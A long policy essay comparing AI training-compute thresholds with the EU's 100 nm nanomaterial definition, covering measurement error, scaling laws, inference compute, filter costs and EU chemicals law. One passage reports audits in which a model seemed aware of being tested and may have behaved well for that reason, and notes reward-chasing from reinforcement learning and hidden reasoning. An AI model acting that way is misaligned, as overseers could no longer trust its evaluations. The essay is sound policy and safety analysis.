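In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high, and that most of that year's models had taken less than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the figure includes post-training.

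Vladimir Nesov revised one of his published estimates in the same thread. He had guessed that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each one. After Anthropic's statement, he thought 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each were more likely. By the formula above, that lowers the total to about 7.3 × 10^25. Neither revision was outlandish, but together they moved the estimate from three times California's threshold to below it. Nesov also changed his mind about whether Anthropic had used 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

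That factor-of-four error is unremarkable by Epoch AI's standards, but its direction is more of a problem. If outsiders only lacked good information, they should have guessed too low about as often as too high. Kaplan's statement suggests that they consistently guessed too high, as they would if they assumed that Anthropic trained less efficiently than it did. An earlier sign of this appeared in Willison (2025), which includes a note from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model".

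The correction comes from the developer, and nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it from public information. It also covers only "most" models, without identifying which ones were above 10^26. Developers rarely publish these figures because they help competitors. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that McCandlish acknowledged this and said that Anthropic couldn't see other developers' training data either. So it is unclear whether outsiders have overestimated the compute used to train other companies' models too.

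Independent auditors could measure training compute more accurately than outside researchers if companies gave them access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data, partly so that they can monitor how it allocates compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every AI company log its computing jobs, with the chip type and hours for each, and have an auditor check the logs. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. Their aim is to verify how a company divides its compute between research and other uses, but the same logs would also give an auditor much of the information needed to total the operations used to train one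 model.

### Counting operations and counting particles

Measurements of particle size and training compute both depend on what is counted. A laboratory can classify a nanomaterial as an ordinary powder by counting each fused cluster as one particle, and a developer can report a model as below 10^25 operations by leaving out the compute used to generate its synthetic data. The Commission has written detailed rules for both cases, while California has left developers to interpret a single sentence.

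Even a manufacturer trying to measure its own powder's median particle size may get 30 nm from one instrument and 200 nm from another. An AI developer, by contrast, can usually work out its total training compute quite closely from its records, at least once it knows what to include, while outsiders' estimates may be off by a factor of 3, 10 or 31.

Outsiders can't close that gap by examining the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters, but the weights don't include a count of the training tokens, and the formula needs both. Repeating the training run would cost millions of dollars at the size of the European threshold, and would require the developer's data and methods. A regulator who doubts a powder manufacturer can buy the material and send it to another laboratory, but one who doubts an AI developer has to ask that developer for its logs.

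## Do size and compute track what regulators worry about?

Even a perfect measurement of particle size or training compute helps a regulator only if the quantity is related to danger. Both are, but only loosely, even among powders or models on the market at the same time.

### What happens at 100 nm

Nothing in particular happens at 100 nm. For example, the share of a particle's atoms that lie at its surface, where they can react with their surroundings, rises smoothly as the particle shrinks. If the outermost layer of atoms is 0.3 nm thick, it makes up about 1 − (1 − 0.6/*d*)³ of a sphere *d* nanometres across.

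| Diameter | Share of atoms at the surface |
|---|---|
| 1,000 nm | 0.2 percent |
| 100 nm | 2 percent |
| 30 nm | 6 percent |
| 10 nm | 17 percent |
| 3 nm | 49 percent |

In a 100 nm particle, 98 percent of the atoms are inside, in much the same surroundings as in a large lump. The share of atoms on the surface becomes substantial only in the bottom third of the regulated size range.

Auffan and colleagues made the best-known case for a lower limit in *Towards a Definition of Inorganic Nanoparticles from an Environmental, Health and Safety Perspective* (2009). After reviewing how the properties of inorganic particles change with size, they concluded that particles larger than about 30 nm don't generally have properties that call for more scrutiny than the same substance in bulk. They wanted regulators to rely on evidence of new properties instead of size. The nanotechnology trade association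 gave the European Commission the same 30 nm figure a year later.

A 30 nm limit would be a better guide to new chemistry than 100 nm, but some risks don't depend on new chemistry. Rasmussen and colleagues describe how certain nanoparticles can cross from the lungs or gut into the rest of the body, and from the blood through barriers such as the placenta. Researchers have also documented particles moving from the olfactory bulb, which processes smell, to the brain. Such a particle can do harm without unusual properties, simply by reaching an organ that larger particles don't reach. We have no reason to expect every barrier in the body to have the same size limit, or that limit to be 100 nm. Drug developers use an upper limit of 1,000 nm for their nanoparticles, and Rasmussen and colleagues accept that risks may arise above the legal cutoff.

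The clearest evidence of a gradual effect comes from rat experiments by Günter Oberdörster and colleagues in the 1990s, which compared titanium dioxide particles about 20 nm and 250 nm across. Gram for gram, the finer powder caused much more lung inflammation. But when the researchers plotted inflammation against the total surface area of the dose instead of its weight, the results for both powders fell on roughly the same curve. The finer powder was worse mainly because a gram of it has about twelve times as much surface. If that is the mechanism, harm per gram rises steadily as particles shrink, with no jump at 100 nm.

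That result applies to a dust that hardly dissolves and isn't very reactive. Other materials behave differently, and size then explains much less.

### Chemistry, shape and coating

After reviewing 25 years of research, Rasmussen and colleagues report that nanoparticles of metals and metal oxides are sometimes more toxic than larger particles of the same substance, but not always. One study they cite, by Heinlaan and colleagues (2008), found both outcomes in a single set of tests on bacteria and small crustaceans. Copper oxide nanoparticles were roughly 50 times as toxic as coarse copper oxide. Zinc oxide was very toxic in both forms, and its toxicity differed between them by less than a factor of three. Titanium dioxide was harmless in both forms.

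Solubility explained most of this. Zinc oxide released enough dissolved zinc to poison the organisms whether its particles were fine or coarse, while fine copper oxide released far more copper than coarse copper oxide did. A regulator who knew only the particle sizes would have judged copper oxide correctly but been wrong, or nearly so, about the other two.

Shape can make thicker nanotubes more harmful than thinner ones, the reverse of the expected order. In the 2008 mouse experiment that consumer groups cited to the Commission, the nanotubes that caused asbestos-like damage were about 85 and 165 nm across, while nanotubes 10 to 15 nm across did little harm. The thin tubes were in short tangles, which immune cells can engulf and clear away, but the thick ones were long and fairly straight. The EU definition classifies a fibre by its width and ignores its length.

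A nanomaterial's risks also depend on its coating. Derfus, Chan and Bhatia found in *Probing the Cytotoxicity of Semiconductor Quantum Dots* (2004) that cadmium selenide nanocrystals could kill liver cells in a dish by releasing cadmium, a toxic metal, and that a suitable coating prevented this. Particles also pick up coatings in blood or river water, where other molecules stick to them and form a layer called a corona. The particles may keep changing for as long as they stay there. One chemical can therefore form many nanomaterials with quite different risks.

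Scientists have long disagreed about whether nanomaterials pose new dangers or mostly ones that toxicologists already knew from other substances. The experiments above fit the second view better. Small size more often makes a familiar hazard worse than it creates a new one. Cadmium, copper and zinc can all be toxic without being nanoscale, and doctors already knew from asbestos that long fibres can be harmful.

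This suggests that regulators should look at solubility, shape and coating as well as size, but laboratories need standard methods for measuring these other properties. In mid-2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that develops test methods for chemicals, was still working on methods to measure how fast nanomaterials dissolve in body fluids and to identify their coatings. Size was the property that regulators had the best chance of measuring across every material, although it was never the best predictor of harm.

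### What scaling laws establish

AI law relies on a similar simplification. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were largely assuming that more pretraining leads to more advanced capabilities. The best evidence for this assumption is the scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to the compute used to train it.

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. If it always gave the right token a one-in-eight chance, its loss would be about 2.08, using natural logarithms. This is equivalent to a perplexity of 8, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better prediction.

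In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of training compute:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute cuts a model's loss by about 11 percent. Some scaling trends of this kind held over a range of more than ten million to one. Toxicologists have no comparable trend that holds for nanomaterials in general.

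The scaling law describes models built in the same way, however, and a developer with cleaner data or a better design gets a different curve. The law also forecasts how well a model predicts the next word, which regulators don't care about for its own sake.

Test scores come closer to what regulators worry about. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores on an index that combines many tests, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on the same 2 trillion tokens, so their training compute depends almost entirely on their size. The 7 billion parameter version scored 94.5, the 13 billion version 103.4 and the 70 billion version 113.6. From the smallest to the largest, training compute rose tenfold, from 8.4 × 10^22 to 8.4 × 10^23 operations by the usual formula, and the score rose by 19 points. A 34 billion version that Meta didn't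 release scored 102.9, slightly below the 13 billion version, but the index has wide margins of error for models this old.

Compute is a much poorer guide to ability when the models come from different developers. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. R1 scored 139.3 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.2, well within the margin of error. R1 has about 37 billion active parameters, and its base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Later training probably brought the total to around 4 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold of 10^25. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-4.5, but it was the company's largest model at the time and almost certainly took more than 10^25 operations. The two models were therefore probably on opposite sides of the threshold, despite their similar scores.

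Scaling laws also don't show which abilities will come with a given improvement in loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for watching loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss, on OpenAI's own measure, falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, but he adds that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

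### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan replied to Pachocki in December 2026 with evidence that models with almost the same loss can differ widely in ability. The table's figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on Kaplan's article. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for an update Anthropic released in October 2024.

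| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The losses are comparable only within each company, because the two companies measure loss on different text and in different units. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the loss.

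OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit set anywhere between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, and o3 learned a great deal that way.

Kaplan was arguing against a competitor's proposal and chose examples that suited the argument. But the difference in scores also appears on Epoch AI's public index, where o3 scored 146.8 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.2, with margins of error that don't overlap. The losses are harder to check because only the companies can measure them.

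OpenAI's data show the same pattern over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Scores on Epoch AI's index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 152 for GPT-5.2. Some of the flatness in loss may come from the measurement, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and tested the models on a small sample of text.

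None of this counts directly against the legal thresholds, because they use training compute, which includes reinforcement learning. If o3's extra ability had taken many extra operations, they would have counted toward a compute threshold. The important question is how many operations such gains take.

Training a model to reason seems to take surprisingly little compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o further training in reasoning. That training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48 to 77 percent, and scores on the hardest problems in a mathematics test rose from 50 to 95 percent. The 2020 scaling law implies that using the same compute for more pretraining would have lowered the loss by about half a percent.

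A rule that counts all operations equally would treat the change from GPT-4o to o1 as a compute increase of less than 10 percent. That estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI is guessing at both the base model and the amount of compute. o1 also spends longer on each answer, so training doesn't account for the whole gain. But the results for DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero model are similar. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from below 20 percent to 71 percent with reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

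California's threshold has the same problem with the Claude models. According to the writer Willison quotes, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most capable of the three Sonnets in the table, was not a 10^26 model. The two earlier versions were presumably below that figure too, so the threshold doesn't distinguish among the three, although their scores differ by more than ten points.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A model with a very low loss will almost certainly be capable, but one with a higher loss may also be capable, depending on its later training. This is a problem for a filter, which has to give some assurance about the models it lets through.

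### Compute spent after training

A model also uses compute every time someone runs it. This inference compute can go into longer reasoning, more attempts at a problem, or hours of work by an agent, which is a model that uses tools such as a code editor to carry out a task in many steps. The legal thresholds generally don't count inference compute, except in special cases such as generating training data.

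*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that testers usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task. AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, raised the limits and measured how the scores changed.

- On public software engineering tests, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25 percent. On mathematics and academic questions, going up to 5 million raised it by about 22 percent.
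- In AISI's own set of cybersecurity tasks, agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million.
- One simulated attack on a computer network would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimated each model's "time horizon" for cybersecurity, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete 80 percent of the time. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million, with no change in the models or the compute used to train them.

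These additional tokens take little compute compared with training. For a model with 200 billion parameters that took 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train, generating 50 million tokens takes roughly 2 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the training compute. Lawmakers couldn't solve the problem by adding inference compute to the total, because a single dangerous task would barely change the total. The amount of inference also depends on whoever runs the model, so the developer can't know it in advance.

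More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and hacking fits that description fairly well.

Training still matters, because newer models gained more from a larger inference budget than older ones did. Inference compute seems to multiply the ability a model already has, so a weak model doesn't become a strong one just by running for longer. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the developer made up the difference at inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and AISI's results don't show a trade-off of that size.

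Tools can also improve a model's performance without changing its training compute. Epoch AI notes that o3 does significantly better with them. Nanoparticles also change after they leave the factory, as they dissolve or acquire a corona, but buyers of zinc oxide can't make it seven times as potent by spending more on electricity.

AISI's findings also complicate the usual defence of compute thresholds, which is that they are only used to select models for testing and the test results determine what happens next. If the testers allow too few tokens, a model can pass the tests and still be dangerous when someone runs it with more.

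### Whether more capable models are more dangerous

Researchers have studied the last step, from capability to risk, less than the step from compute to loss. For misuse, the connection is fairly direct. A model that can carry out a 14-hour cyberattack is more useful to a criminal than one that stops after two hours.

It is less clear that larger models are more likely to misbehave on their own. According to 机器之心, Anthropic ran automated audits on four Claude models that had entered post-training together, and scored each for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions. Lower scores are better, and the models with the most pretraining scored best. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the largest, at 2.67.

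Kaplan called the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also seemed aware of being tested more often than the other models, and may have behaved well for that reason. Kaplan's explanation is that a better pretrained model draws broader lessons from training in good behaviour, while intense reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase high scores if even one task rewards the wrong thing. If this is right, two models with the same training compute can pose different risks depending on how their developers divided that compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

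A larger model might misbehave less often but be harder to catch when it does. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives human overseers less to inspect. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing models to become less reliable as loss falls further.

### How wrong a filter can be

Particle size is most informative for comparing two grades of the same substance, and training compute for comparing two models built by the same method. Both are much less reliable for comparisons across substances or developers, which regulators have to make. New behaviour is more likely at small particle sizes and large amounts of training compute, but it doesn't begin at 100 nm or at 10^25 operations.

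Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is an imperfect guide to a model's capabilities. Epoch AI suggests that regulators could use compute to find the models that deserve scrutiny, without expecting it to predict exactly what those models can do. The most advanced capabilities will probably still appear first in the models that use the most compute. Ansari considers training compute useful for a first screening but not enough on its own.

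How accurate a first screening has to be depends on what it costs. Checking a flagged item is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the item is dangerous, *r* is the share of the harm that a check would prevent, *H* is the harm a dangerous item would do, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose that a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage, which is the property-damage figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk, that a check prevents a tenth of the harm on average, and that it costs $1 million. The check then pays for itself if more than one flagged model in 100 is dangerous. If the duties cost $50 million, at least half the flagged models would have to be dangerous.

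These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why defenders of a filter can accept even 99 false alarms out of 100 when checks are cheap. David Dana relied on the same logic when he argued that a definition of nanomaterials could safely cover many harmless ones. The argument weakens quickly as lawmakers attach heavier duties to the threshold.

The argument is much weaker when a threshold misses dangerous models or materials. If a 1-in-100 chance that a model is dangerous justifies a check above the line, it also justifies one below it. A threshold is therefore in the wrong place if the models or powders just outside it are about as likely to be dangerous as those just inside. Among the four OpenAI models in the table above, a loss limit that caught only GPT-4.5 would have missed the two with the highest scores. These four models were chosen to make a point, so they can't be used to estimate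 an error rate for compute thresholds. The toxicology studies can't be used to estimate one for the 100 nm limit either, because researchers didn't choose their materials to be representative of those on the market.

Regulators can reduce misses by setting thresholds that cover more materials or models, but this brings more false alarms. For example, the Commission's scientific advisers recommended in 2010 looking for nanoscale particles in materials with a median size of up to 500 nm. An AI compute threshold would have to be below about 4 × 10^24 operations to cover DeepSeek-R1.

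A regulator can also tolerate more misses if other rules cover what its threshold misses. A powder outside the EU definition of a nanomaterial is still subject to ordinary chemicals law, so its maker may avoid the nano-specific questions but still has to answer others about safety. The provider of a general-purpose model below Europe's 10^25 threshold still has documentation duties, and the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk. In California, a company that has never trained a model above 10^26 has no duties under SB 53, however capable its models are. California has the least protection against misses of the three, even though more models fall below its higher threshold.

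## What happened once the size threshold was in law?

The European Commission's 2011 definition of a nanomaterial did not bind companies until a law adopted it. The Commission wanted every EU law to use the same definition, so that a company would have to classify each powder only once. Fifteen years later, EU laws still define the term differently, so the same soluble powder can count as a nanomaterial in a wound dressing but not in a face cream.

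### Five laws, four definitions

The EU's cosmetics law dates from 2009, before the Commission's definition. As the Nanotechnology Industries Association quotes it, the law covers "insoluble or biopersistent and intentionally manufactured" materials with external dimensions or an internal structure between 1 and 100 nm. A biopersistent material stays in the body for a long time. The law sets no minimum percentage of nanoscale particles, so a company can't tell from it how to classify a powder in which a fifth of the particles are nanoscale.

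The laws on biocides (such as disinfectants and pest control products) and medical devices adopted the 50 percent rule in 2012 and 2017, respectively. Unlike the biocides law, the devices law also includes particles that form by accident. An amendment to REACH, the main chemicals law, used nearly the same wording as the biocides law and applied from January 2020.

Lawmakers kept older wording for food. The novel foods law of 2015 regulates "engineered nanomaterials", which are intentionally produced materials with a dimension "of the order of 100 nm or less", or with functional parts "many of which" are that small. The Commission had replaced both phrases with numbers in 2011. The rules on food labels use the same definition as the novel foods law.

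The table applies these definitions, and the French national register's, to six materials. It does not show exemptions that laws make for other reasons, such as REACH's exemption of many natural minerals from registration.

| Material | Cosmetics | Biocides, REACH | Medical devices | Novel foods | French register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured insoluble powder, 70 percent of particles nanoscale | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
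| The same powder, 20 percent nanoscale | unclear | no | no | unclear | no |
| Manufactured powder that dissolves quickly in the body, 70 percent nanoscale | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Natural mineral powder, 70 percent nanoscale | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dust formed by accident, 70 percent nanoscale | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Manufactured insoluble coarse grains with nanoscale pores | yes | no | no | possibly | no |

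Powders with a substantial share of nanoscale particles, but less than half, have caused the most trouble. Rasmussen and colleagues point out that any percentage threshold leaves some of these powders on the market as ordinary materials. The food and cosmetics laws avoid that problem by setting no percentage, but companies and inspectors can then disagree about what the laws cover.

### Notification and labels

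The cosmetics law is the best example of the size threshold working as a filter. Since 2013, for most kinds of nanomaterial, a company has had to notify the Commission six months before it sells a cosmetic containing the material, and to supply data on particle size and toxicity. If the Commission has doubts, it asks its scientific committee on consumer safety for an opinion.

The committee picked out the notified materials that gave grounds for concern. In March 2024 the Commission banned twelve of them from cosmetics, mostly forms of gold, platinum, copper and silver. It also restricted a thirteenth, hydroxyapatite, which manufacturers may use in toothpaste but not in sprays. Toxicologists judged materials that had been identified using the definition, which is how defenders of a filter say it should work. But the bans came eleven years after notification began, and for several of the materials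 the committee had too little data to say whether they were safe.

The labelling rules had less effect. Cosmetics companies must put the word "nano" in brackets after the name of any nanomaterial in the ingredients list, and food companies have a similar duty. French inspectors reported in 2018 that most of the cosmetics they had tested, and more than a third of the foods, contained unlabelled nanoparticles. Inspectors tend to test products they already suspect, so these figures don't describe the whole market, but they suggest that shoppers couldn't assume a product without a "nano" label was free of nanoparticles.

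Few companies have come forward with a nanomaterial for use in food. The first one authorised under the novel foods law, in 2022, was an iron compound for food supplements, according to the OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026), a collection of government reports.

### What the French register collected

None of these laws gave governments information on which nanomaterials companies were making, or how much. The Commission declined to set up a compulsory EU register and instead created an observatory that collects existing information. Umweltbundesamt's *Good to know about nanomaterials* explains that the observatory places no duties on producers or importers. France, Denmark, Belgium and Sweden therefore introduced their own reporting duties.

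France was the first country to require companies to file a yearly declaration of the nanomaterials they make, import or distribute. The French Ecology Ministry (2025) cites a decree of February 2012 as setting the scope of this duty, which starts at 100 grams a year and applies only to intentionally produced materials. Companies must give each material's identity, quantity and uses, and the names of their professional customers.

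In 2013, the first year, companies filed about 3,400 declarations covering roughly 500,000 tonnes. The next year they filed more than 10,000, but the tonnage fell to about 400,000. Several companies in a supply chain may declare the same material, so the number of declarations is a poor guide to the number of materials.

Most of the tonnage covered by the definition was carbon black, silica, calcium carbonate and titanium dioxide. Carbon black strengthens car tyres, and calcium carbonate is the main ingredient of chalk. Politicians had worried about a new technology, but factories had been making all four materials for decades before anyone called them nanomaterials.

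Regulators therefore spent much of their effort on materials that people had long used and that manufacturers saw no reason to treat as new. This doesn't show that the definition was wrong, because an old powder can be harmful too.

The quality of the French data was also disappointing. ANSES, the national agency for food, environmental and workplace safety, reviewed the register in 2020 and found that much of the information about the particles was missing or too poor to assess risk. A company could comply by declaring a name and a tonnage, and many did little more. Even so, the EU could soon use the register to tell how many companies were ignoring a different law.

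### The missing REACH registrations

From January 2020, a company that registered a substance under REACH had to describe any nanoforms of the substance separately, including their size, shape and surface treatment, and supply safety data relevant to them. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which runs the system, expected updated registrations for about 300 substances. It based that figure on the French and Belgian registers and the Commission's catalogue of nanomaterials in cosmetics, according to the National Law Review's *ECHA Urges Companies to Provide More Data on Nanoforms* (2020). By late February it had received 95 submissions, covering 36 substances.

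About half of those submissions failed ECHA's first check, which tests whether a dossier is complete. The Nanotechnology Industries Association lists some of the reasons, from basic administrative mistakes to poor justification for treating several nanoforms as one group. Companies complained that the guidance had come out only in November, weeks before the duty began.

Those early problems were soon fixed, but the gap remained. By November 2020 ECHA had 157 dossiers, 140 of them complete, for 60 substances. That was a fifth of the number it expected.

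The expected number may have been too high. According to the Nanotechnology Industries Association, the European pigment makers' association Eurocolour checked 151 pigments and dyes on the EU observatory's list and said that 50 didn't belong there, some because they were soluble. Companies also have to report to the French register from 100 grams a year, but to REACH only from one tonne, so they may have correctly left some of the listed substances out of REACH.

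If Eurocolour was right, and other materials were listed in error as often as pigments, a third of the 300 substances were there by mistake and the true number was 200. Companies would then have registered 30 percent of them. Errors in the list could therefore explain part of the shortfall, but probably not most of it.

Five years later, German authorities reviewed how the rules were working. The Federal Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025) calls them a good first step but reports that many dossiers still lack required data, often including basic facts about the nanoform itself. According to the OECD document, the review also found that companies often don't revise old dossiers, because nothing obliges them to, and that ECHA has examined only a few of the dossiers that cover nanoforms. Some of the necessary test methods don't exist yet or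 don't suit nanoforms.

Companies and authorities have found it especially difficult to decide which nanoforms are similar enough to group. A pigment maker may sell dozens of grades of one substance that differ slightly in size or coating, and testing each on animals would be slow, expensive and cruel. REACH therefore lets a company register a "set of similar nanoforms" with shared data. In 2023 ECHA started a two-year project to develop criteria for similarity, beginning with a review of more than 1,000 papers.

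Eurocolour and VdMi (2025), a joint reply from the pigment makers' European and German associations, rejects most of the German criticism. The associations say the dossiers are complete and contain no data gaps. They agree that the grouping rules are too complicated, but warn that abolishing them would mean killing thousands of animals for little new knowledge.

The two sides may partly be talking about different things. ECHA's completeness check tests whether a company has filled in every required part of the dossier, so a dossier can pass with weak or irrelevant studies. Nearly all of the 2020 dossiers could therefore be complete while many still contained too little useful information for a toxicologist.

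The associations' best argument is that old safety studies don't need repeating. If a pigment has had the same particle sizes for fifty years, researchers who tested it in 1985 were testing a nanomaterial without calling it one. This argument is sensible where a company can prove that the particles haven't changed, but it doesn't cover hazards that the older studies never looked for.

The associations also dispute the German authorities' suggestion that some missing nanoforms come from customers who turn coarse powders into fine ones without registering the result. They reply that breaking solid grains down to the nanoscale takes far more energy than ordinary manufacturing uses, and that most commercial nanoforms are already that small when chemists make them. Neither side says how many nanoforms customers produce this way.

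By mid-2025 ECHA was still checking registrations for nanoforms of titanium dioxide, and a detailed evaluation of nanoscale zinc oxide was unfinished. REACH had produced more data than before, but a company that supplied poor data had so far run little risk of anyone noticing.

### Titanium dioxide in food

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, paper, toothpaste and sunscreen. As the food additive E171, it whitened sweets, chewing gum and icing. Pigment makers aim for grains of 200 to 300 nm, because that size scatters visible light best. But the grains vary in size, so some always fall below 100 nm.

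The share of particles in food-grade titanium dioxide with a dimension below 100 nm was disputed. *Titanium Dioxide Nanoparticles in Food and Personal Care Products* (Weir et al., 2012) reported about 36 percent, based on electron microscopy. Other laboratories reported different shares for different samples.

At 36 percent, E171 would not be a nanomaterial under the 50 percent rule. Its status under the food definition is less clear, since 36 percent could well count as "many". Manufacturers argued that they weren't engineering a nanomaterial, because the small particles were an unwanted part of a coarser pigment. Most foods containing E171 carried no "nano" label.

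While this argument continued, French researchers reported in 2017 that E171 had caused early signs of tumours in the colons of some rats. France suspended its use in food from January 2020. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which had raised no safety concern about the additive in 2016, concluded in May 2021 that it could no longer consider E171 safe.

EFSA's reason was that titanium dioxide particles might damage DNA. It had not shown that they do so in people who eat E171, but it couldn't rule this out, so it couldn't set a safe daily amount. In January 2022, the Commission removed E171 from the list of permitted food additives with Regulation 2022/63 and gave food companies six months to stop using it. Drug makers could keep using it because the Commission feared a sudden ban would cause medicine shortages.

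The ban applies to E171 whatever its particle size, so regulators never had to settle whether it was legally a nanomaterial, which companies and campaigners had argued about for years. EFSA considered nanoparticles closely, using its guidance on assessing them, but found no clear link between the particles' physical properties, including size, and the results of the DNA tests. It also couldn't identify a size above which the concern disappeared.

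EFSA has since treated another common additive in much the same way. Silicon dioxide (E551), which stops powdered foods from clumping, barely dissolves in water, so EFSA gave it a full nanoscale risk assessment. The assessors asked whether people might swallow very small particles, and didn't require a majority of the particles to be below 100 nm before doing the assessment.

### Titanium dioxide in the lungs

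A separate dispute was about inhaling titanium dioxide dust, for example when handling the powder at work. In 2016, France's ANSES proposed that the EU classify titanium dioxide as a presumed human carcinogen by inhalation. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment preferred a weaker category, "suspected" carcinogen, which the Commission adopted in 2019.

The classification had its own size threshold. It covered powders in which at least 1 percent of the particles were 10 micrometres or less in diameter, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium dioxide* (2025). Ten micrometres is 10,000 nm, a hundred times the nanomaterial limit. Dust below roughly that size can get past the throat, so the threshold was more obviously connected to the hazard than 100 nm would have been. A powder of 250 nm grains would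 not have counted as a nanomaterial under the EU definition, but it would have been classified as a suspected carcinogen.

Manufacturers, importers and users of titanium dioxide sued. In November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification, ruling that the Commission had made a manifest error in judging a key scientific study to be reliable.

In that study, some rats that breathed very fine titanium dioxide developed lung tumours. If a rat inhales enough dust of almost any kind, the cells that normally clear its lungs fill up and stop working. The tumours may then result from this overload rather than from anything specific to titanium dioxide. The committee needed the volume of the dust to judge how full the cells were, and calculated it from the dust's weight and density.

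Fine particles clump, and the clumps contain empty space. A clump that is half empty has half the density of the solid, so the same weight of dust takes up twice as much room in a cell. The General Court held that the committee had used too high a density and so had underestimated the overload.

France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court of Justice, recommended overturning the annulment, as Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide* recounts. The judges upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025. They agreed that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself which density was right, since that was a question for scientists. But they found that the General Court was entitled to conclude that the committee hadn't considered everything relevant to the study.

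The classification of titanium dioxide failed because of problems with the evidence that it was hazardous. The Court of Justice of the European Union didn't rule on whether the substance causes cancer, or on the General Court's other objection, that the classification didn't concern an intrinsic property of the substance. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether 10 micrometres and 1 percent were good limits.

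Companies had to print warnings on titanium dioxide powders and many paints after the classification took effect in October 2021. The judgment ended this requirement, as the German testing laboratory eco-INSTITUT (2025) told its customers. By then, the warnings had been in use for almost four years, based on an assessment that the courts found faulty.

### Limits written for a known hazard

Regulators did better with carbon nanotubes, again without using the 100 nm line. In October 2024 the EU, following a German proposal, classified certain multi-walled nanotubes as presumed human carcinogens. According to the OECD document, the classification covers tubes that are 30 nm to 3 micrometres in diameter, at least 5 micrometres long, and more than three times as long as they are wide.

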